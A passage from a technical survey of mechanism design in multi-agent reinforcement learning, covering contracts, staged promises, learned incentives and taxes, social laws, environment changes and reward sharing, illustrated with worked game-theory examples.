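The proof works because the proposer can claim the whole gain. The other agents accept only if they get at least their payoff without a contract, $V_j^{\text{reject}}$. With $W^*$ for the highest possible social welfare, the proposer can therefore get at most

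$$W^* - \sum_{j \ne i} V_j^{\text{reject}}.$$

The other agents' payoffs without a contract are fixed, so the proposer gets the most by making the total as large as possible.

In the game with the sacrifice, for example, the first agent can pay the second 1 of the 5 it gains from the sacrifice. The second agent then gets as much as it would from mutual defection, and the agents' total is the full 5, which the trained mediator could not reach. If the second agent makes the proposal, it can demand 4 and leave the first with 1.

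Agents that can only accept or refuse therefore gain nothing from the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues find that if more than one agent can propose, welfare may fall short of its maximum, because an agent can use its own contract to improve what it would get by refusing another agent's proposal. They suggest that designers who care about fairness limit the number of transfers, though this may reduce welfare.

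### Contracts in Clean Up

Christoffersen and colleagues also trained reinforcement learners with contracts in groups of two, four and eight. In Clean Up, where an apple was worth 1, the proposer chose a price between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removed, and the other agents split the cost. An agent could then earn its reward by cleaning, and the others paid because they needed the apples.

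Applying a standard learning algorithm directly to the game with contracts worked less well in Clean Up with four and eight agents. The proposer has to judge a contract by how the others respond, and early in training they have not yet learned to respond well, so a good contract can look bad. The researchers' remedy, MOCA, trains agents under randomly chosen contracts for the first 90% of episodes, then freezes their behaviour in the game and trains only their decisions to propose and accept contracts.

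With MOCA, social welfare in Clean Up was at least as high as when a single controller chose all the agents' actions. Agents that learned separately, with or without gifting, did much worse. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the single controller may have failed to learn the best behaviour. The results therefore don't show how close the contracts came to the optimum.

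Contracts also helped in a traffic game where cars block an ambulance. The ambulance loses 100 for every step of delay and each car loses 1, so total welfare is highest when the cars wait. But waiting makes the cars worse off unless the ambulance pays them. In a harvesting game with two agents, separate training gave the highest welfare because there were enough apples for both.

In all these games, the researchers chose in advance what a contract could reward. The agents in Clean Up had to learn how much to pay for cleaning, but not that cleaning was worth paying for. Christoffersen and colleagues say that designing contracts by hand is an obstacle to using them in more realistic settings, where nobody may know which behaviour causes the loss in welfare.

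### When everyone can make promises

Each agent in these experiments could veto the contract. Jackson and Wilkie showed earlier that promises can backfire when they need no consent. Geffner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an uneven game of chicken.

| | Second agent swerves | Second agent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First agent swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| First agent goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

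The total is highest, at 3, when the first agent swerves and the second goes straight. If the first agent promises to pay the second 20 in exactly that outcome, swerving while the second goes straight would give the first agent −19, which is worse than a crash. The first agent will therefore go straight whatever the second does, and the second has to swerve. The first agent gets 2 instead of 1, and the total falls to 2. A promise that never has to be paid can therefore lower welfare as well as raise it.

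One solution is to let any agent cancel all promises before play starts. Geffner and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it gives agents power over contracts between others. They propose making promises in small steps instead:

1. In each round, every agent promises payments for particular outcomes, up to a small limit $\delta$ per outcome. It can also promise to destroy some of its own payoff.
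2. All promises become public and binding.
3. The agents vote on whether to hold another round. If anyone votes no, they play the game with the promises made so far.

In one example, two agents each choose A or B. They get 0 each if both choose A and −2 each if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first agent gets 10 and the second gets −3. Without payments, both choose A. If promises are limited to 1 per round, the first agent can promise the second an additional 1 for mutual B in each of six rounds, after which mutual B gives them 4 and 3. If either agent deviates during these rounds, the other stops the process and both choose A. This threat is credible because switching alone from mutual A lowers an agent's payoff by 2, and promises of at most 1 per round cannot make that worthwhile.

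Geffner and colleagues prove that staged promises can achieve the highest possible total payoff in any finite one-round game with a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium. Roughly, an equilibrium is non-degenerate if small changes in payoffs shift it only slightly. For any division of the highest total that gives every agent more than this equilibrium does, there is a limit $\delta$ for which the game with staged promises has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those payoffs. Non-degeneracy matters because without it, a single small promise can destroy the equilibrium that serves as the threat.

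Geffner and colleagues' theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, whereas Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem covers every equilibrium. Agents still have to agree on how to divide the gain, and each prefers a different division. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default such as an equal split. They also argue that bad equilibria cannot be much worse than those of the original game, because any agent can stop after the first small round. They did not test learning agents. The number of rounds grows as the limit shrinks, so learners would have to discover a long sequence of promises that brings a benefit only at the end.

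### Learning which incentives to offer

In the thermostat example, a designer can work out the right payments from the agents' payoffs. A designer that does not know those payoffs has to learn what to pay. In 2022, Yang and colleagues proposed a designer that calculates how its incentives change the agents' next learning step and adjusts those incentives accordingly.

Suppose agent 1 must pay agent 2 a price $\kappa$ per degree, and both agents start from their old pushes of 2 and −2. At fixed pushes, changing $\kappa$ has no effect on social welfare because the transfer cancels out. But it does change what the agents learn. If each moves its push by 0.1 times the slope of its payoff, the new pushes are $2 - 0.1\kappa$ and $-2 + 0.1\kappa$, and social welfare becomes

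$$W = -2 - (2 - 0.1\,\kappa)^2.$$

At $\kappa = 0$, the slope of this expression is 0.4, so the designer raises the price. With small enough steps, the designer keeps raising it while the agents push against each other and lowers it if they overshoot. The price settles at $\kappa = 2$, the same as in the contract above.

This calculation requires a model of how the agents learn. A designer without one can treat the agents as a black box by trying an incentive, waiting for them to settle and measuring the result. Mguni and colleagues did this in 2019 in work on tolls and other incentives. At prices of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the thermostat agents settle at total payoffs of −6, −3, −2 and −3, so the designer would pick 2. However, each incentive tested requires a complete training run.

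Helou analyses a version with performance guarantees. A principal pays a single agent, and the agent's actions affect both their rewards and the next state. In the first phase, the principal finds the smallest payment that gets the agent to take each action in each state. That payment is

$$\tau_s(a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting in its own interest afterwards. The principal tries a payment for a batch of episodes, checks how often the agent takes the action, and narrows down the right amount by repeated halving. In the second phase, it uses reinforcement learning to decide which actions are worth paying for.

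Helou's theorem states that average social welfare approaches the optimum as the number of episodes grows. It assumes that the agent's total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes whatever the payments, that exploration reaches every state often enough, and that the batches are long enough for the agent to adapt to each payment. If the payments are exact, the agent earns what it could have earned without them, and the principal keeps the entire gain, like the proposer of a contract.

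The pollution experiment described earlier did not test this two-phase method. Helou set its fixed subsidy in advance to cover the agent's private cost, and the agent learned to take the detour early in an episode, before much pollution had built up. This shows that even a crude payment can help when the designer knows roughly what cleaning costs, but it gives little evidence of how well a principal could learn the right amounts.

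### When the rewards change

An incentive that works today may be too small if rewards grow. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, study methods in which agents reward or penalise one another during training. In MATE, one such method, agents exchange tokens of fixed value. With $T$, $R$, $P$ and $S$ for the payoffs of a lone defector, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and a lone cooperator, the token must be worth at least

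$$\max\left\{P - S,\; \tfrac{1}{3}(T - R)\right\}.$$

The token has to be worth 5 in the prisoner's dilemma used here. If all payoffs become ten times as large, the agents face the same dilemma, but the token has to be worth 50.

The alternative, called DRIVE, uses differences between the agents' rewards:

1. An agent whose last step went at least as well as expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
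2. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own.

Suppose agent 1 defects repeatedly while agent 2 cooperates, so agent 2's average is −5. Agent 1 reports 7, and agent 2 replies with $-5 - 7 = -12$. Agent 1's reward falls to −5 and agent 2's rises to 7, so they swap payoffs. Cooperation is then better against both cooperators and defectors. Altmann and colleagues prove that this holds in every prisoner's dilemma, and still holds if all agents' rewards shift or grow by the same factor.

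The proof assumes the full swap, which happens only after agent 1 repeatedly exploits agent 2. After a long run of cooperation, agent 2's average is still about 2. A first defection then earns agent 1 about $7 - 5 = 2$, the same as cooperating. The penalty grows only as further defections pull down agent 2's average.

Altmann and colleagues compared the methods in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two versions of a coin-collecting game and a harvesting game with twelve agents. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well in the larger games. When rewards changed during training, agents using DRIVE kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when one schedule pushed the rewards close to zero. MATE's performance usually fell sharply. LIO, an older method in which agents learn what incentives to give each other, still worked under changing rewards in the four-agent coin game but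 not in the other games.

DRIVE depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly. An agent that understates its average reward can impose an undeserved penalty on a neighbour and collect the difference. The method compares rewards directly, so it would misidentify which agent is being exploited if only one agent's reward scale changed. Unlike a contract, DRIVE needs no agreement before play, because the designer builds the exchange into the agents' training.

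### When to impose penalties

Penalties can also depend on the state of the environment. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (Cao, Hua and Liu, 2026) compares fines that apply when a shared resource is abundant with those that apply when it is scarce. In their model, a large population faces a prisoner's dilemma at every resource level, and the more successful action spreads.

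The table uses the payoffs from one of Cao and colleagues' examples, with a fine of 1.6 for defection. The resource grows when more than 83% of the population cooperates. Average payoffs do not include fines.

| When the fine applies | Stable outcome | Resource level | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Everyone cooperates | 100% | 3.5 |
| Abundance | Everyone defects | 0% | 2.5 |
| Scarcity | 83% cooperate | 16% | 3.1 |

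A fine charged when the resource is abundant can preserve full cooperation because it exceeds the 1.5 that a defector gains under those conditions. But the fine disappears as the resource runs out, so a population with a depleted resource has no incentive to restore it. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, only populations that started with high cooperation and a healthy resource reached the good outcome.

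A fine for defecting when the resource is scarce rules out complete defection, but it weakens as the resource recovers, and defection becomes attractive again. With a fine of 1 instead of 1.6, half the population cooperates and the resource still runs out. With other payoffs, the share of cooperators and the resource level can keep rising and falling.

Cao and colleagues conclude that early penalties work better, which is true for a population that mostly cooperates and still has a healthy resource. If a population has already depleted its resource, the late fine in the table is better, because the early fine leaves it at 2.5. A fine of 1.6 at every resource level would exceed any gain from defection in this example and lead to full cooperation from any mixed starting point, so timing matters mainly when constant enforcement is too expensive.

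## Planners that change the rules or the environment

Whoever sets a fine for defection is a planner, because the fine doesn't require anyone's consent. Planners can also limit what agents may do, or change the environment so that the same actions have different effects. In the thermostat example, a tax, a limit and a change to the equipment can each halve the agents' effort.

| Planner's setting | Each agent's effort | Each agent's payoff |
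|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −3 |
| Each agent pays the other half the square of its own push | 1 | −1.5 |
| No push may exceed 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| The equipment works at half strength | 1 | −1.5 |

At half strength, a push of 1 moves the temperature by only half a degree, so pushing is less worthwhile. Stronger versions of each measure bring the payoffs closer to −1 each, which gives the highest possible total.

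### The two-level problem

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe the planner as a leader and the agents as followers. The planner picks settings $\phi$, such as tax rates. These settings define a Markov game $M^\phi$, the agents learn policies $\pi$ for that game, and the planner gets a score $w$ that depends on the result:

$$\max_{\phi}\; w(\phi, \pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \text{ is a Nash equilibrium of } M^{\phi}, \quad D(\phi_0, \phi) \le \delta.$$

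$D$ measures how far the new settings are from the current settings, $\phi_0$, and $\delta$ limits how much the planner may change at once. The score can be the sum of the agents' payoffs or the payoff of the worst-off agent, and in this framework the agents vote on which to use.

Each round starts in the state where the previous one ended, but the planner maximises only the current round's score. In a fishery, such a planner could look successful by letting the boats take fish needed for the next round. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues leave longer-term objectives to future work.

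Agents need time to adapt to a change, and the planner can misjudge its effects until they have. Suppose that in the thermostat example the planner installs more efficient equipment, cutting the penalty on effort from 0.5 to 0.1 times the squared push. At the old pushes of 2 and −2, each agent's payoff rises from −3 to −1.4. But once the agents have adapted to the lower penalty, each gets only −11, as in the earlier calculation. If both best-respond in every round, their payoffs don't drop below −3 until the fourth round, so a planner that checked the results after two rounds would conclude that the change had worked.

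The new game may also have several equilibria. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues define the planner's optimum by assuming that the agents play the equilibrium the planner prefers. Suppose a planner can either keep the stag hunt or replace it with a game whose only equilibrium gives each agent 3.5, for a total of 7. Under this assumption, the planner keeps the stag hunt, expecting a total of 8. If the agents hunt hares instead, the total is only 6.

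Settings that suit the agents in a simulation may also harm agents who want something different. Banning all pushes raises the thermostat agents' payoffs from −3 to −1. If both agents instead wanted the room one degree warmer, each would push by 0.4 and get −0.12, and the ban would lower that to −1. A limit of 1 would not harm these agents, because they never reach it. Moderate settings give up some welfare if the planner is right about what the agents want, but can do less damage if it is wrong.

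### Taxes learned in simulation

*The AI Economist* (2020) introduced the best-known planner of this kind, which learns to set income tax rates while simulated workers learn how to respond. Higher taxes can make incomes more equal, but they discourage work. The planner sets the same brackets and rates for everyone, and neither it nor the workers start with any knowledge of economics.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) call this kind of training highly unstable. Each tax change alters what the workers should do, and each change in their behaviour alters which taxes are best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the system therefore trains in two phases. The workers first learn to deal with random taxes, then the planner starts to learn alongside them. The 2020 version also used entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for staying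 somewhat random to keep it from settling too early.

In a simple one-step economy, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the optimal tax, so the system can be checked against theory. According to the survey, the learned rates matched the formula to within statistical noise. In longer simulations, where no exact solution was available, Zheng and colleagues report substantial improvements over other tax rules, both in the sum of the workers' utilities and in the trade-off between equality and productivity.

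*The AI Economist* also claims that its taxes perform well when workers behave strategically. Workers can gain from such behaviour under an annual tax if its rates do not rise steadily. Suppose the rate is 0 on the first 10 of income, 40% on the next 10 and 20% above that. A worker who earns 20 in each of two years pays 8 in total. If the worker shifts income so as to earn 10 in one year and 30 in the other, the total falls to 6.

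But a simulation covers only the responses its designers included, and real taxpayers can also emigrate or work off the books. The survey cautions that the ranking of tax rules could change if other responses were included or welfare were measured differently. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up, describes its work as a proof of concept and does not endorse using the learned policies in practice.

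*LLM Economist* (2025) replaces the trained networks with language models. Workers choose how much to work, and at the start of each tax year the planner can change the rate in each bracket by up to 20 points. This limit prevents unrealistically large changes, much like $\delta$ in the formula above. The prompts include the best results so far, so the models can learn from them without updating their parameters.

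### Planners that infer hidden traits

Workers with different skills respond differently to the same tax, but a planner often cannot observe skill. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, propose a planner that infers such traits from behaviour. Their method, SWM-AP, repeats the following steps:

1. The planner runs episodes with real agents and records them.
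2. One network infers each agent's trait from the complete record of an episode. A world model learns to use these traits to predict what the agents will do under a given policy.
3. Another network learns to infer the same traits from the partial record available while an episode is still running.
4. The planner trains on the recorded episodes and on imagined ones from the world model, which reduces the number of real episodes it needs.

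The tax test used the AI Economist's simulation, in which four agents gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for income. The planner set rates for seven tax brackets every 100 steps without seeing the agents' building skills. SWM-AP had similar productivity to PPO, a standard learning algorithm without a world model, and markedly higher equality. MBPO, which has a world model but does not infer traits, had much lower productivity. Each method had only three training runs.

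The score in this test was equality multiplied by productivity. If a tax cuts productivity from 100 to 80 but raises equality from 0.5 to 0.7, the score rises from 50 to 56. In their theory, Zhang, Huang and colleagues instead define social welfare as the sum of the agents' rewards. Work lowers those rewards, but productivity counts the agents' income without subtracting the effort behind it.

In a second test, with a larger group, the planner placed five facilities for 32 agents, each with one of two hidden traits. SWM-AP reached an average final reward of 6.62, compared with 6.57 for Dreamer, which also uses a world model, and 6.55 for PPO. The standard deviation was about 0.06 for both SWM-AP and Dreamer, so the difference between them may be due to chance. SWM-AP had a clearer advantage in training speed. It needed about 275,000 steps to reach MBPO's final reward of 6.43, while Dreamer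 needed 301,000 and PPO 354,000.

In a third test, the planner reassigned four agents to teams every ten steps. Each agent could produce one resource and store another, but earned a reward only if a teammate produced what it could store. Larger teams required more upkeep. SWM-AP again earned the highest total reward. It identified the agents' types more reliably when it trained only on the start of each episode. Later in an episode, the model could predict the agents' next movements from recent ones without working out their types.

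The theory behind SWM-AP assumes that an agent with a given trait always responds to a policy in the same way. This was true in the facility test, where the agents followed fixed rules. In the tax test the agents kept learning, so the same tax could have different effects early and late in training. The theory therefore does not explain the encouraging result in the tax test.

### Social laws

A social law forbids certain actions so that agents don't get in each other's way. Shoham and Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 1992 for settings without chance events. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends it to Markov games. The goal is a law under which each agent can plan as if it were alone and still do nearly as well as it expects.

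Their measure, $\alpha$-robustness, takes four steps to calculate:

1. For each agent $i$, find the best policies if all others follow a default, such as standing still. Call the expected reward $E_i$.
2. List every action that is optimal for each agent in each state of this simplified problem, since several may tie.
3. Let all agents choose from their lists in whatever way is worst for agent $i$. Call agent $i$'s expected reward in this case $F_i$.
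4. Divide $F_i$ by $E_i$ and take the lowest ratio over all agents:

$$\alpha^* = \min_i \frac{F_i}{E_i}.$$

If all rewards are positive and every agent obeys the law and plans in this way, each agent gets at least $\alpha^* E_i$. The calculation requires much less compute than solving the whole game because each agent plans without considering the others' choices.

The smallest example is a square of four cells. One agent must get from the north-west corner to the south-east, and the other must make the opposite trip. Each gets 1 for arriving and 0 if they collide. Each has two equally short routes, so they may meet halfway. A law that allows only clockwise movement sends them along different sides, and $\alpha^*$ becomes 1. A counter-clockwise law works as well.

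A law can also be safe but too restrictive. Suppose a low speed limit gives $\alpha^* = 1$ and $E_i = 6$, while a higher limit gives $\alpha^* = 0.5$ and $E_i = 10$. The guaranteed reward is 6 under the low limit and 5 under the higher one. If the higher limit's robustness $\alpha^*$ rose to 0.7, that limit would guarantee 7 and become the better law.

Fernandez and colleagues tested this trade-off in grids where slow moves cost 2 and always succeeded, while fast moves cost 1 but sometimes slipped into another cell. A collision cost 100. When fast moves could slip, a law requiring slow movement helped two agents that passed each other in opposite lanes. For agents that swapped corners under the clockwise law, requiring slow movement helped in short grids but not in long ones, where the extra cost of each slow step added up. Without the clockwise law, it raised the cost of the trip without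 making it more robust. When fast moves never slipped, requiring slow movement had no benefit.

These results assume that every agent obeys. In the square with four cells, obedience is also in each agent's interest, since an agent that moves counter-clockwise while the other moves clockwise collides with the other. The law selects one of two good equilibria, like a rule about which side of the road to drive on. A fishing quota is different because a boat that exceeds it catches more. Fernandez and colleagues leave incentive compatibility to future work.

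### Changing the environment

Planners can also alter the transition function. Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018), in *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, study this for a single agent. Their examples include a driver who chooses tyres and a city that adjusts its traffic lights. An ordinary Markov decision process has one transition function, whereas a configurable one has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition functions. The task is to find the best combination of environment $P$ and policy $\pi$:

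$$(P^*, \pi^*) = \arg\max_{P \in \mathcal{P},\, \pi \in \Pi} J(P, \pi),$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of available policies and $J$ is the agent's expected discounted reward.

The algorithm improves the policy and the environment in small steps. It calculates a lower bound on how much a proposed change will raise $J$, with a larger penalty for changes that depart further from current behaviour. It uses this bound to produce a sequence of environments and policies whose performance never falls. The method requires knowledge of how the configurable part of the environment works.

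The guarantee depends on the policy and the environment serving the same goal. When agents are self-interested, a step that looks safe can lower welfare, as the more efficient thermostat equipment did.

### Testing walls that nobody has built

Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Should I tear down this wall?*, look for useful changes to an environment with several agents. Their method, OBOE, trains a neural network on recordings of ordinary play to predict each agent's future reward from the current state. It needs no earlier trials of the changes. To evaluate a change such as adding a wall, it edits a copy of the state to include the wall, predicts everyone's reward, and calculates the total reward or the inequality between agents. It picks the change with the best predicted result.

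The researchers tested OBOE with groups of five trained agents. In a harvesting game where apples grow in rooms, the planner could add or remove part of a wall at step 30 of 1,000. The table shows the average change in total reward compared with no intervention, where the total was about 585. The benchmark tried every option four times in the real simulator and picked the one with the best average.

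| How the planner chose | Adding a wall | Removing a wall |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −1.5 | +12.9 |
| OBOE, best of three network types in each case | +13.4 | +44.4 |
| Simulator benchmark | +71.2 | +37.8 |

OBOE did very well at choosing walls to remove, with a gain of nearly 8%. It can beat the benchmark because the benchmark relies on four trials, which give noisy results when agents act partly at random, while OBOE's network was trained on about 200,000 episodes. When adding walls, OBOE achieved only about a fifth of the benchmark's advantage over random choice. The recordings contained no free-standing walls, so the network had to extrapolate how agents would behave around them. When OBOE added walls to reduce inequality, even its best network left inequality slightly higher than it would have been with no changes.

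On a scale where random choice scores 0% and the benchmark scores 100%, OBOE averaged 56% across 11 tasks and three types of network. This average is a poor measure of social welfare, because six of the tasks were to lower the total reward or raise inequality. Only the two tasks in the table were to raise the total.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address how learning agents might change their policies in response to the planner. Their agents had finished training before the walls changed. An agent that kept learning might learn to guard a new doorway, or strip a room it could not reach before. OBOE is therefore best suited to changes that bring benefits before the agents have time to adapt, or to narrowing a list of options for fuller testing.

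### Installing a chosen equilibrium

A planner can start from the behaviour it wants and change the rewards to fit, instead of searching for settings with good results. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) do this for two-agent zero-sum games in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*. They require the chosen policies to be the only Markov perfect equilibrium, so the agents cannot settle on a different one.

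This is possible exactly when the two agents randomise over the same number of actions in every state and the target value, which is agent 1's expected total reward, lies strictly inside the range that the limits on rewards allow. When a convex function measures the size of the change to the rewards, an efficient algorithm can get as close as desired to the smallest change that works.

In a simplified version of two-finger Morra, each agent shows one or two fingers. Agent 1 wins 2 if both show one, wins 4 if both show two, and loses 3 if they differ. In equilibrium, each shows one finger with probability 7/12, and agent 1 loses 1/12 per round on average. Raising agent 1's win of 2 to 2.04 and reducing its loss of 3 to 2.86 makes the game fair without changing how the agents should play.

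The cheapest modification depends on when the planner pays. If it pays once for every change to the published rewards, the Morra changes cost $0.04 + 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.32$. If it instead pays the difference each time a changed reward comes up, they cost about 0.08 per round.

When the target does not involve randomisation, this continuing cost can be zero. In matching pennies, agent 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A third party could announce that agent 1 wins 2 when it shows heads and agent 2 shows tails. Heads is then agent 1's better choice whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 limits its loss to 1 by also showing heads. Agent 1 wins every round, and the outcome with the changed reward never occurs. Wu and colleagues note that both benevolent and malicious parties could use their method.

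The method cannot raise social welfare, measured as the sum of payoffs, because the payoffs in these games always add up to zero. But it can make a game fairer or its equilibrium easier for people to find. It does not change the transition function, so it does not cover the walls and heaters described above.

### Steering a single agent

A planner may be able to influence only one agent. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this case in games where all agents share a team reward. These games can have several equilibria that are equally good for the team. The planner gives one agent an additional goal, and a small network that feeds into that agent's learning helps it pursue the goal without neglecting the team's.

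One test used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on conventions to give useful hints. The planner rewarded one player for following a human convention. The group reliably adopted the convention, while groups without the intervention did not. Steering every agent produced similar team scores but often failed to establish the convention. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to the difficulty of giving many agents compatible goals. Their method requires the designer to know in advance which agents' decisions affect which others.

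This approach suits the stag hunt when the agents are self-interested. If the planner gets one agent to hunt the stag, the other does best by hunting it too, and then neither gains by going back to hares. The planner can withdraw once both have learned to hunt the stag.

The thermostat example has only one equilibrium, so the planner would have to keep control of an agent. If it holds agent 2's push at 0, agent 1 makes its usual best response and gets −0.33. Agent 2 gets −2.8, only slightly better than its −3 in equilibrium, so most of the gain goes to agent 1, which the planner doesn't control.

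### When agents can undo the change

None of these experiments lets agents pay to reverse what the planner has done. The closest case is a set of tests in Clean Up, where Kramár and colleagues moved players to new positions and the players could walk back. In these tests, even the simulator benchmark raised the total reward by less than 1%, but the group was already collecting close to the maximum number of apples.

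Changing a variable that agents already control gives them a reason to change it back. In the thermostat example, if the planner directly warms the room by one degree, agent 1 heats less and agent 2 cools more, so the room ends up only 0.2 degrees warmer. The agents' total payoff falls from −6 to −6.24.

Halving the strength of the equipment works better, because it weakens the agents' means of pushing back. Suppose each agent can pay to restore its own equipment. If only agent 1 does so, its payoff rises from −1.5 to −0.98 and agent 2's falls to −3.06. Agent 2 then gains 0.06 by restoring its own, since both end up at −3. The planner's change therefore lasts for both agents if restoration costs more than 0.52 per round, for one agent if it costs between 0.06 and 0.52, and for neither if it costs less than 0.06. If restoration is a single payment with permanent effect, the cost that deters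 it is ten times higher at a discount factor of 0.9.

Under the limit of 1, an agent can undo the change only by breaking the rule. An agent gains 1/6 by exceeding the limit if the other obeys. If both already push by 2, an agent that returns to the limit loses 1.5. A fine of 1 would therefore keep obedient agents within the limit but would not bring them back once both had broken it. Stricter limits could raise welfare more, but they need larger fines. A complete ban on pushing needs a fine of at least 2/3 to keep agents obedient, four times the 1/6 needed for the limit of 1.

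A tax works only on what the planner can observe. Under the tax in the opening table, agent 1 gains 0.59 per round if it can hide its pushes from the planner, slightly more than it would gain by restoring its equipment.

The clockwise law and the stag hunt intervention are the most durable, because once agents adopt the new behaviour, none of them gains by abandoning it alone. A planner can use this kind of intervention only if the game already has a good equilibrium. In the thermostat example, the planner has to keep enforcing its limit, keep collecting its tax, or make its change to the equipment too expensive to reverse.

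## What higher welfare costs in stability, consent and fairness

The simplest way to raise social welfare is to train every agent on the total reward, so that they all have the same goal. This requires no mediator, contract or tax. Two agents trained this way cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and don't push in the thermostat example.

### When everyone learns from the total reward

An agent that maximizes the total payoff ends up worse off than a selfish agent it plays against. In the prisoner's dilemma, it keeps cooperating with a defector, losing 5 in every round while the defector gains 7, because that total is higher than the 0 and 0 they would get if both defected. The gap is smaller in the thermostat example. If a selfish agent heats the room, the other agent cools it, since any temperature other than 0 lowers the total. In equilibrium, the selfish agent gets −1.53 and the other bears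 the larger loss, −2.31, though both do better than the −3 each would get if both were selfish.

Ivanov and colleagues raise this objection to summed rewards. It is much weaker when one company runs every agent. For example, outsiders are a risk to robots on a public road, but not to the same robots in a warehouse where they meet only each other.

Even with a single owner, some agents have to do the unpleasant work. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) trained five agents on their total reward in Clean Up, and three always ended up eating apples while the other two cleaned the river. A robot fleet can work like this without harming anyone, but if the five agents earn money for five different people, two of those people get nothing.

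### Agents that learn how much to share

D3C lets the agents themselves learn how far to share their rewards. The self-interest level described earlier uses one fixed share for everybody, whereas here each agent $i$ has its own weights $A_{i1}, \dots, A_{in}$, which are non-negative and add up to 1. They determine how agent $i$'s reward is split among the agents' learning goals. Agent $j$ then learns from

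$$r_j' = \sum_{i} A_{ij}\, r_i.$$

If agent 1 earns 10 and gives 20% of it to agent 2, which earns 2 and keeps everything, agent 1 learns from a reward of 8 and agent 2 from a reward of 4. The total is still 12. Because agent 2 now receives a share of agent 1's earnings, its own reward falls when it reduces those earnings.

Gemp and colleagues want the agents to choose weights that lower the price of anarchy. Calculating it would require the best joint behaviour and the worst equilibrium, which learners don't know. They therefore derive an upper bound on a local version, which considers only behaviour between the agents' current policies and their next ones. With $f_i$ for agent $i$'s loss after sharing, $\Delta t$ for the size of a learning step and $\mu$ for a constant that the user sets, agent $i$'s part of the bound is

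$$\rho_i = 1 + \Delta t \cdot \max\left(0,\; \frac{d}{dt}\log f_i + \frac{\lVert \nabla_i f_i \rVert^2}{\mu f_i}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is positive when the agent's loss is growing. The second term is large when the agent could still cut its loss a lot by changing its own behaviour.

The learning rule for reinforcement learners is simpler. Each agent starts by keeping about 99% of its reward, then tries a slightly different split for a random number of training steps. If its return falls, it moves its split away from the one it tried. Otherwise, it leaves its split almost unchanged. Gemp and colleagues compare this to win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

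One test of D3C uses a road network with four drivers. Each driver takes one of two routes, and each route has a stretch that takes 45 minutes and another that takes 10 minutes per car using it. With two cars on each route, everyone needs 65 minutes. A new shortcut links the two stretches that slow down with traffic. Any single driver gains by taking it, but once all four do, everyone needs 80 minutes. Ordinary learners converged to 80 minutes, a price of anarchy of 80/65, or about 1.23. Agents using D3C came close to the 65-minute optimum on average.

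In Clean Up, D3C raised both total and individual reward compared with selfish training. The agents took turns cleaning, and each ended with a positive return. Cooperation was unstable in a coin-collecting game, where picking up the other agent's coin earns an agent 1 and reduces the other's reward by 2. Under various training settings, the agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins, and then cooperated again.

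Gemp and colleagues guarantee only that sharing leaves the total reward unchanged. They cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem as proof that no mechanism can guarantee this together with the highest welfare, voluntary participation and incentive compatibility. They read the theorem broadly, since it concerns trade between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. The thermostat contract met all four criteria because everyone knew the agents' payoffs.

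D3C has no central coordinator whose failure would stop the system, but every agent must broadcast its reward to the others. An agent's owner could report a false reward, or keep training the agent on its original reward and ignore any stake it received.

### Why a shared goal can be hard to learn

An agent that learns from the total reward has to work out which part of it came from its own actions, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose ten agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount. The total then has ten times the variance of one agent's reward, so an agent needs roughly ten times as many trials to detect an effect of the same size.

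It is the likely cause of a failure that Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, report. They used InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors over 100 years of climate change. Each company decides how much of its capital to spend on mitigation, and each investor decides which companies to fund. The yearly probability of a damaging event such as a drought is

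$$P_t = \frac{\mu t}{1 + \lambda U_t} + P_0,$$

where $U_t$ is everything the companies have spent on mitigation so far, $\lambda$ is how effective that spending is, $\mu$ sets how fast the risk grows, and $P_0$ is the starting risk. Mitigation therefore works through a lasting change in the environment that benefits every company.

With the original settings, the measured price of anarchy was close to 1, so there was little conflict between the companies' own interests and the group's. Duque and colleagues show in a simplified version that a dilemma exists only for intermediate values of $\lambda$. If mitigation is too weak, it isn't worth the money even for the group, and if it is strong enough, selfish companies pay for it anyway. They made mitigation 70 times as effective in the full simulation to produce a dilemma.

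They then trained agents to maximize the sum of all rewards and increased the number of companies and investors while keeping the starting capital fixed. Summed rewards led to high total wealth with up to two companies and two investors. With more agents, two standard learning algorithms, including one whose critic sees information from all agents, settled on worse outcomes in ten training runs.

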